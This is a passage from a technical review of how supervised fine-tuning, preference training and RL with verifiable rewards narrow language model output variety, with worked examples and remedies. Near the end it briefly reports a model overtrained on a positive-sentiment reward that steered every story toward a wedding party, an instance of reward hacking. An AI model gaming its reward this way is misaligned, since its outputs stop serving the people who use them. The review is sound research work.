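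The RL-Zero result is some evidence against the objective view, because these models kept nearly all their variety even though they had no KL penalty, which should allow the sharpest policies. But they also improved much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K they answered 50 to 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety under any of the four explanations.

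### Stories and contested questions

On WritingPrompts, a story-writing task, the base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, compared with 2.6 for both the final Think and Instruct models. A language model judge rated the trained models' stories above the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero models kept almost all the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons. SFT caused most of the narrowing in both lines, removing 56% of the base model's embedding distance in Think and 49% in Instruct, so the broader Instruct data reduced the narrowing less here than on average.

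The Think models lost even more variety on PRISM, which includes contested questions about values. Their embedding distance there fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues argue that examples from two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives such questions need. They also point out that their measures cannot show which perspectives disappeared. A model's answers could vary widely and still omit a minority view.

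### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because they all reason in the same format first. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, which made the models answer directly. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but embedding distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that switching off reasoning does not restore variety on any task.

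Their own results for summaries contradict the last part of this conclusion. Turning off the final Think model's reasoning raised embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news articles. But the win rate against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% for the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for the news articles, so the extra variety may consist largely of poor summaries.

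### Wrong answers and correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of mistakes from narrowing among correct answers by using six tasks whose answers a program can check. The last column of the table gives the fall in embedding distance among correct answers as a percentage of the fall among all answers. A value near 100% means correct answers became more alike by almost as much as answers overall.

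| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Second fall as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
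| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On most of these tasks, removing errors accounts for less than half of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues put the share for MBPP at 38%, but their published distances give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The low figure for HumanEval is unreliable because the base model solved only 14% of those problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its variety among correct answers is measured on at most 23 problems.

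Variety among correct answers has a practical use. When a program samples 16 answers and takes the most common one, scattered mistakes tend to be outvoted. On GSM8K, this voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. The algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because one RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model without reasoning.

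The study covers one model family at one size and does not vary the data independently of other factors. The Think and Instruct lines differ in their starting checkpoints, answer formats and preference pairs as well as their SFT sources. A direct test would train the same base model on several SFT datasets that differ only in the number of teachers.

### How supervised fine-tuning passes on the variety of its examples

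SFT lowers the cross-entropy between the examples and the model. With unlimited data, the best model reproduces the distribution of the examples exactly. If two teachers wrote all the examples, it reproduces their narrow range. A teacher such as DeepSeek-R1 has itself gone through reinforcement learning, so narrow SFT data can carry over the effects of another model's training objective.

Varied examples should have the opposite effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the collision probability *C*, the chance that two responses to the same prompt coincide. For a data distribution *p* and a model *q*, they prove that

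$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

SFT directly reduces this divergence, which is measured from the data to the model. Suppose four answers to a survey question are equally common, so that two people agree 25% of the time. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, two responses from the model must agree between 15% and 35% of the time.

They then fine-tuned four small instruction-trained models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with less variety than human solutions and others with more, and fine-tuning on the human solutions moved both groups towards the human level. Ordinary SFT can therefore make a narrow model more varied, at least on the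 kind of question it trains on.

A small dataset can make a model's answers less varied than the population's. If a model copied the answers of five randomly chosen people to the survey question above, two of its responses would agree 40% of the time on average, instead of 25%. If it copied only one person's answer, it would always give that answer. SFT datasets often contain only one response per prompt, although real models also start with knowledge from pre-training, which can push the error in either direction.

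Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, explain how the standard loss narrows a model. Suppose a model continues "I like" with "tea" 40% of the time, "music" 30%, "coffee" 20% and "rain" 10%, and the training example has "coffee". The gradient raises the logit of "coffee" by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so it penalises "tea" most, even though "tea" is a good continuation. Repeated training on this example shifts probability to "coffee" until it has all of it.

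In the simplest form of their alternative, GEM, each update takes probability only from the model's most probable word, here "tea", and training stops once "coffee" becomes the most probable. "Music" and "rain" keep most of their probability. The full method instead uses a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities in the update, made by raising them to the power 1/*c*, with *c* below one, and rescaling. At the optimum this copy matches the data, so the model's own probabilities are those of the data raised to the power *c* and rescaled. If 80% of examples use one word and 20% another, a *c* of 0.5 gives those words probabilities of 67% and 33%.

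With Llama 3.1 8B, GEM beat standard SFT by 5 points on chat and 8 points on programming when the models could make repeated attempts. It often matched standard SFT with half as many samples. Skobelev and colleagues name two newer losses with the same purpose, SED-SFT and TOFU, but their results suggest that enough varied data can serve that purpose without a special loss.

Examples can also narrow a model when they come from the model itself. In the form of self-distillation that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, a copy of the model receives one of the model's own correct answers and then, as the teacher, scores new answers token by token. The teacher gives higher scores to answers that resemble the one it received, which is usually of the most common kind.

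Suppose a model uses approach A twice as often as approach B, both approaches are correct, and seeing an example of either multiplies its odds by nine. Two thirds of the examples use A, so the average effect favours A. Under Nicolicioiu and colleagues' formula, the best policy prefers A by 4.2 to 1 with no KL penalty and by 2.9 to 1 with β at 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and equal rewards would keep the odds at 2 to 1. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also tested a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions. Self-distillation settled on one group at every β they tried, while GRPO kept both whenever β was above zero.

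They found a similar pattern in Qwen3-1.7B on a task of finding paths through a graph. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, but further attempts solved few more problems. It failed completely on a harder set where some of the usual routes were blocked.

### Typicality bias

Preference labels could narrow a model even if its SFT data were varied. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar, predictable text. The paper cites psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process.

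They use the reference policy's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the target distribution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

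The policy now gives more probability to whichever of two equally good responses was already more common. This explanation also depends on β, because the exponent approaches one as β grows.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate both correctness and overall helpfulness. They found an α of 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base, and 0.65 with another base model. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than a response one standard deviation less typical.

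With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If one of two equally good jokes is twice as probable as the other under the reference policy, the formula makes it about 100 times as probable in the target. Lowering β to 0.01 makes it about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> times as probable.

These figures greatly overstate the measured effect. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of *L* tokens each, the exponent that matches their estimate is 1 + α/(β*L*). At β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.29 for 20-token jokes, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 2.4 to 1. For 200-token answers, it is about 1.03, and the odds hardly change. The bias could still matter for short responses when β is small. At β = 0.01, the same 2 to 1 odds between the jokes become about 14 to 1.

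A positive α also does not prove that raters are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the more predictable one may be easier to use. In a broader check on four preference datasets, five base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62% of pairs. That check did not hold quality constant, so it cannot show whether raters preferred those responses for their familiarity or their quality.

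In many recent datasets, language models supply the preferences instead of people. If preference training also made these judges favor predictable text more strongly, each generation of models could make the next one's output less varied. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds little evidence of such a shift. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges.

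Some methods correct the data before training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality responses when building preference data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on a varied set of valid outputs.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. A user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke several times. A narrowed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, but the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a list of different jokes. Their theory also predicts that the stated probabilities can approximate the reference policy's distribution, which a list without probabilities cannot do.

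The tests used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt. The table gives averages across models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Variety is measured as embedding distance, expressed as a percentage, and another language model scored quality.

| | One response at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
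| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, accounts for most of the gain (59% for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes). Human raters, who scored variety from 1 to 4, also favoured the version with probabilities. For jokes, it scored 3.01, against 2.93 for the plain list and 1.83 for single requests. For stories, it scored 3.06, while the plain list barely improved on single requests (2.76 against 2.74).

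*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over a prompt that simply requests all the answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

More capable models gained more from the method. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the increase in variety was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. Smaller models sometimes wrote worse responses when they also had to estimate probabilities. Users can ask for more unusual responses by setting a limit on their probability, such as below 1%.

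Verbalized sampling also produced more useful training data. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each type of prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set, using solutions from another model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 27.2% before fine-tuning. It fell to 26.1% with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with questions requested as plain lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling.

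These results show that a narrowed model can still produce many of the alternatives it rarely gives when asked for a single answer. Asking for a list could help whatever caused the narrowing, so the results do not show that typicality bias was the cause. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when the model is used cannot fully solve the problem, but the change they tested was switching off reasoning, which does not ask the model for alternatives.

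## The view that the course of training narrows the model

Training usually ends well before the policy reaches the target distribution, so the finished model depends on the updates along the way as well as on the objective. In one run described below, a model answered only 77% of its training problems correctly after 20 passes through them, although the best policies for its objective would score 100%. The updates matter most in RLVR without a KL penalty, where the objective does not determine how varied the correct answers will be.

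### Why likely answers grow fastest

As Sinha and colleagues showed, a common correct answer gains on an equally rewarded rare one because the policy samples it more often. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, calculate the effect for the basic policy-gradient algorithm, assuming that each response has its own logit *z*. One update changes the logit by

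$$\Delta z(y) = \eta\, \pi(y)\, A(y)$$

where η is the learning rate and *A* is the advantage (reward minus average). Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and η is 1.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Advantage | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Change in logit | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Probability after | 67.5% | 9.7% | 22.8% |

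The rare answer loses probability even though it is correct, because the common answer gains more than the wrong one loses. If small updates continue until the wrong answer has 1%, the common answer has about 96% and the rare one 3%. A target with a KL penalty would preserve the six-to-one ratio between the common and rare answers.

Another algorithm, the natural policy gradient, changes each logit by η*A*(*y*), without the factor π(*y*). The logits of both correct answers would then rise by the same amount, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at six to one. The two algorithms maximise the same objective, so the difference in variety here comes entirely from the course of training. Developers rarely use the natural policy gradient for language models because it takes too much computation.

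### The entropy mechanism

Cui and colleagues also derive how a small update changes entropy:

$$H_{k+1} - H_k \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\; \pi(y) A(y)\big)$$

When the more likely responses also get the larger upward pushes, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example above, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83. If the rare answer were the only correct one, the same update would raise entropy to 0.92. Training therefore narrows a model most readily when its most likely answers are already correct. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easier problems.

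Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy *R* and average next-token entropy *H* followed the same kind of curve in every run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

*e<sup>H</sup>* is roughly the effective number of next tokens the model chooses among, and accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. Accuracy reaches its maximum, *b* − *a*, at zero entropy, where the number is one. If *a* were 0.2 and *b* were 0.7, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero.

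For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms produced the same curve, which suggests that *a* and *b* depend on the model and data. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found different patterns when they used different starting models or responses the policy had not generated.

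The fitted curve is weak evidence that the course of training causes the narrowing. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives roughly the same relation by assuming that the policy passes through softer versions of the target distribution. A similar curve could therefore appear if training only moved the model towards a narrow target.

The covariance formula allows a more direct test, but the results conflict. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 runs, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations, perhaps because the derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice. *Beyond the Sampled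 Token* (2025) adds that average entropy can miss shifts among the few most likely tokens.

### Overtraining in RLVR

Narrowing can continue after training has stopped improving a model's first answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They sampled eight answers per problem and used no KL penalty. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 72%.

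On two harder benchmarks, average first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20. Success within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan and colleagues argue that most updates could not have improved pass@256. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts has an estimated *p* of 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

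They apply this to every problem with at least one success, which is too broad. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has about a 4% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight, but its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%.

An experiment supports the argument more firmly. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256, and the drop was larger at higher rates. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

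### Strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) describe a more abrupt failure in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They trained Qwen and Phi models with three RLVR algorithms (GRPO, DAPO and GSPO) and with two versions of GRPO that penalise divergence from the reference policy. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose under all five methods and later fell sharply.

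They explain this by grouping answers into strategies. Two answers share a strategy if a training update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to updates on other answers. On competition mathematics, these strategies largely matched recognisable solution methods.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, the three algorithms tend to concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. They attribute the sudden fall to the conflict between these two results.

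The evidence that training narrows the model is stronger than the evidence that using fewer strategies leads to wrong answers, since a model could use one sound method for each problem and still answer correctly. Yuan and colleagues' model lost variety over 20 epochs without a sudden fall in first-attempt accuracy. Huang and colleagues also exclude multiple-choice tests such as GPQA from their second theorem because different problems share the same few possible answers.

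To detect the problem early, they compare the gradients of a group of answers with respect to the model's logits. Their index divides the squared length of the summed gradients by the sum of their squared lengths. It is about 1 for unrelated answers and equals the number of answers when the gradients are identical. In a GRPO run, the index passed their warning threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed.

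A third theorem instead supports the view that the objective narrows the model. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best strategy's by enough relative to β, the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy even with a KL penalty. The penalty's failure in these runs therefore need not come from the course of training.

### Where DPO moves probability

The DPO loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the pair. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that lowering the probability of an unlikely response can sharpen the whole distribution, which they call the squeezing effect.

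The gradient that lowers one response's logit also raises every other response's logit in proportion to that other response's own probability. The table shows one update with a learning rate of 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing down D | 80% | 14% | 6% | 0.2% |
| After pushing down A instead | 60% | 28% | 11% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains ten points, mostly from B and C. Pushing down A instead spreads probability among the alternatives. Preference datasets often contain responses from people or other models, which the policy would rarely write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason DPO tends to work better on responses sampled from the policy.

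DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. If both responses were single tokens with separate logits, the effects of the two pushes on all other tokens would cancel exactly. In longer responses, the pushes act on predictions that follow different words, so their effects need not cancel.

Ren and Sutherland tested small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs, tracking the probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, even the preferred responses and rephrased versions of them became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This increase may explain why some models trained with DPO repeat phrases.

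Training can also shift probability to a response with the wrong meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely even though the loss improves. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, while "Yes" became much more likely. The update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of "No" and "Never", so much of their shared negative meaning cancels out and the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

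The same thing happened when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, yet after DPO the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Preferring one refusal over another does not reward compliance, so the rewards cannot explain the drop.

Razin and colleagues could use the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair to predict which pairs would cause displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall in refusals. Displacement doesn't necessarily reduce variety, though, because the lost probability can go to many responses.

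*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies a third problem. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to a response's probability is larger for the less likely of the two responses. In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 2%, so the gradient on the rejected response is five times as large. But the imbalance depends on the choice of variable. By Ma and colleagues' formula, DPO changes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts.

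One correction gave more weight to the preferred response's gradient but left the value of the loss unchanged. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's share of safe answers from 68.2% to 77.7%. This correction comes close to changing only the course of training, but the altered gradient no longer leads to a minimum of the loss. A second version made training unstable, and 67.6% of the model's answers were safe. Neither test measured the variety of answers.

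### Stopping early and controlling entropy

If later updates mostly narrow the model, the simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. Yuan and colleagues tried stopping sooner with a reinforcement learning method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The table also includes their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG).

| | MinervaMath: pass@1 | MinervaMath: pass@256 | OlympiadBench: pass@1 | OlympiadBench: pass@256 |
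|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4% | 80.9% | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 5 epochs | 36.0% | 79.4% | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| 10 epochs | 37.6% | 78.3% | 37.3% | 74.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.9% | 77.9% | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| 20 epochs with BBG | 37.1% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 78.5% |

Training for five epochs produced most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy and preserved much of the starting model's pass@256. BBG instead weights each problem by how much further training on it should raise pass@*k*, given its successes so far. With eight attempts per problem and *k* = 256, the weight is 8.7 after no successes, 0.27 after one and below 0.01 after two or more. The experiments used *k* = 16, which spreads the weight more widely. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

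Other remedies slow the fall in entropy during training. Cui and colleagues first tried an entropy bonus. Weights of 0.001 or less had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not give higher accuracy than other methods, and an ordinary KL penalty lowered accuracy.

They then limited updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method excludes a small random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, while their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.6% with KL-Cov for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

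GRPO's usual limits on the size of each update also affect entropy. The algorithm ignores part of an update once a token's probability has risen or fallen too far relative to the policy that generated it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. Neither limit appears in the formula for the target distribution, so a developer can change how varied a model's outputs become without changing its rewards or β.

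Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses. This makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO lowers their probability, which weakens the squeezing effect. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, change the loss to limit the influence of rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to excessive gradients from rejected responses that the model already rates as poor. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces squeezing by changing the optimiser.

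### Rewarding quality and variety together

Some methods counter the advantage of common answers by rewarding variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called DARLING, which samples several responses to a prompt and uses a classifier to group those with the same meaning. It then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two keeps two thirds of its quality score, while the others keep all of theirs.

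The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. In the table, "distinct answers" is the number of responses with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2.

| | 8B: distinct answers | 8B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
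| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The original 70-billion-parameter model suggested Amazon all four times it was asked for one place to buy a leather wallet. After training with DARLING, it suggested Bellroy twice, Fossil once and Coach once.

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to each prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt in six different roles. An answer whose quality is above a threshold receives a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest other answer. The threshold is based on the starting model's responses to the same prompt.

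A Qwen3-8B model trained this way gave 40 different shades of blue when asked 100 times to name one, up from 18 before training. Its average score on seven general benchmarks also rose by 10.3 points. Some of the variety comes from changing the role in the prompt, and leaving the role out restores the model's usual way of answering.

Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning to counter strategy collapse. Another model writes four hints for each training problem, each suggesting a different solution method. The model being trained answers with each hint, and a penalty discourages any method from gaining probability faster than the others. With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe. Adding the hints to GRPO without the penalty left accuracy at 43.3%.

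### Separating the path from the target

Methods that reward variety change the objective as well as the updates, so their success fits both views. The same is true of Soft Preference Learning, which made models more varied by raising the weight on entropy. A new objective changes the gradient from the first update, so it can help even when training stops far from the target. The success of early stopping also fits both views, since it may work by stopping the model before it reaches a narrow target.

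Answers that earn equal reward give a clearer test, because the target of training with a KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions as before training. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained models to choose between 1 and 2, most of the ordinary runs ended with less variety than that target.

Researchers could run the same test on real RLVR problems. With a tiny KL penalty, sampling from the target amounts to sampling from the starting model and discarding its wrong answers. If the trained model's correct answers are less varied than the starting model's correct answers, training has made it narrower than the target. Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of correct answers comes close to this test, but their Think and Instruct models had also gone through SFT and DPO.

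Researchers could score the starting model's responses with a reward model and weight them by $e^{r/\beta}$, as Ziegler and colleagues did to estimate the best possible reward. But at small β, a few high-scoring responses would dominate the estimate.

Longer training at a fixed, positive β could also distinguish the two explanations. If the target is narrow, variety should keep falling as the policy approaches it. If the updates have made the policy narrower than its target, further training should restore some variety, provided the policy still samples the answers that training has made rare.

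## The view that commitment is what alignment should produce

A model's outputs can become less varied without anything having gone wrong. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't need varied answers, and a model that always gives the right one is better than a model that usually does. Some researchers therefore regard a sharp policy as largely the intended result of alignment. They made much of their case in 2022 while arguing about a single OpenAI model.

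### The 2022 dispute over mode collapse

In November 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which a pseudonymous researcher called janus described the strange uniformity of replies from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Even at a sampling temperature of 1, the model gave almost the same reply each time it was asked "are bugs real?", saying that the question had no one answer. It often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. When janus changed some words in the middle of the reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to nearly the same ending, which said that the matter was up to each individual.

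Requests for random numbers gave a similar result. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. For text-davinci-002, 97 was much more likely than any other number. With other wordings, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between 10% and 70%. When the prompt described a fair die, the most likely answer was the highest number. Only a prompt that imitated a Python session produced a fairly flat distribution.

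The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Later that month, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had probably not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation describes a method called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters scored seven out of seven. janus stood by the observations and noted that RLHF could cause the same thing. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, had told janus about a model there that was trained for too long on a reward for positive sentiment and steered every story it was given towards a wedding party.

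Other researchers at Conjecture then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and its answers did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. janus had also reported that text-davinci-002's stories about a chatbot's lawyer kept ending with the narrator walking out, but the base model, davinci, wrote the same ending in six of ten attempts. The researchers wrote that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more mode collapse than other fine-tuning.

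However, they tested few prompts, and next-token entropy can miss repetition that readers notice. The writer gwern replied that a model could choose its words freely and still end every story at a wedding party. The researchers had tried comparing embeddings of whole responses, but gave up when very similar responses had embeddings that were far apart.

The original examples were also less uniform than they had seemed. When a reader reran "Are bugs real?" on text-davinci-002, about half the replies plainly said yes, and 36% began with "There", which usually led to "There is no simple answer". Asking for a clear and concise answer raised the share of direct replies above 95%.

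### Saying "probably" every time

Christiano replied to janus that much of this behaviour was deliberate. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 80%. A base model continues text as its training data might, so it could answer "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. Christiano argued that an assistant should instead answer "probably" every time, so that a person who asks only once can see the uncertainty.

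Even if the model can only answer "yes" or "no", sampling in proportion to its beliefs is a poor strategy. If the 80% is accurate, always answering "yes" is right 80% of the time, while sampling is right in

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of cases. Two people who ask the sampling model the same question will get contradictory answers 32% of the time. Neither can tell from a single "yes" how sure the model was. Someone who drew 16 samples could estimate the probability, but typically with an error of about 10 percentage points.

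On this view, developers want the distribution over responses to have low entropy even when the model is very unsure about the world. For example, a policy that always answers "probably" expresses uncertainty, but its distribution over responses has zero entropy.

Training has to reward "probably", though, and a low KL coefficient amplifies raters' preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flat "yes" to "probably". If the reference policy gives the two equal probability, the target policy at β = 0.1 gives the flat "yes" 98% of the time. Christiano himself expected text-davinci-002 to answer "yes" every time because it was not competent enough to answer "probably".

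Christiano also guessed that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give the answer it would give at a sampling temperature of zero, since that answer is the most likely to be right. The random-number results count against this as a full explanation. Sharpening davinci's distribution would have made 42 the most likely number, but text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, it also seemed unrelated to the ranking from code-davinci-002, which is more likely to be the model that text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned from.

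### Requests with no single right answer

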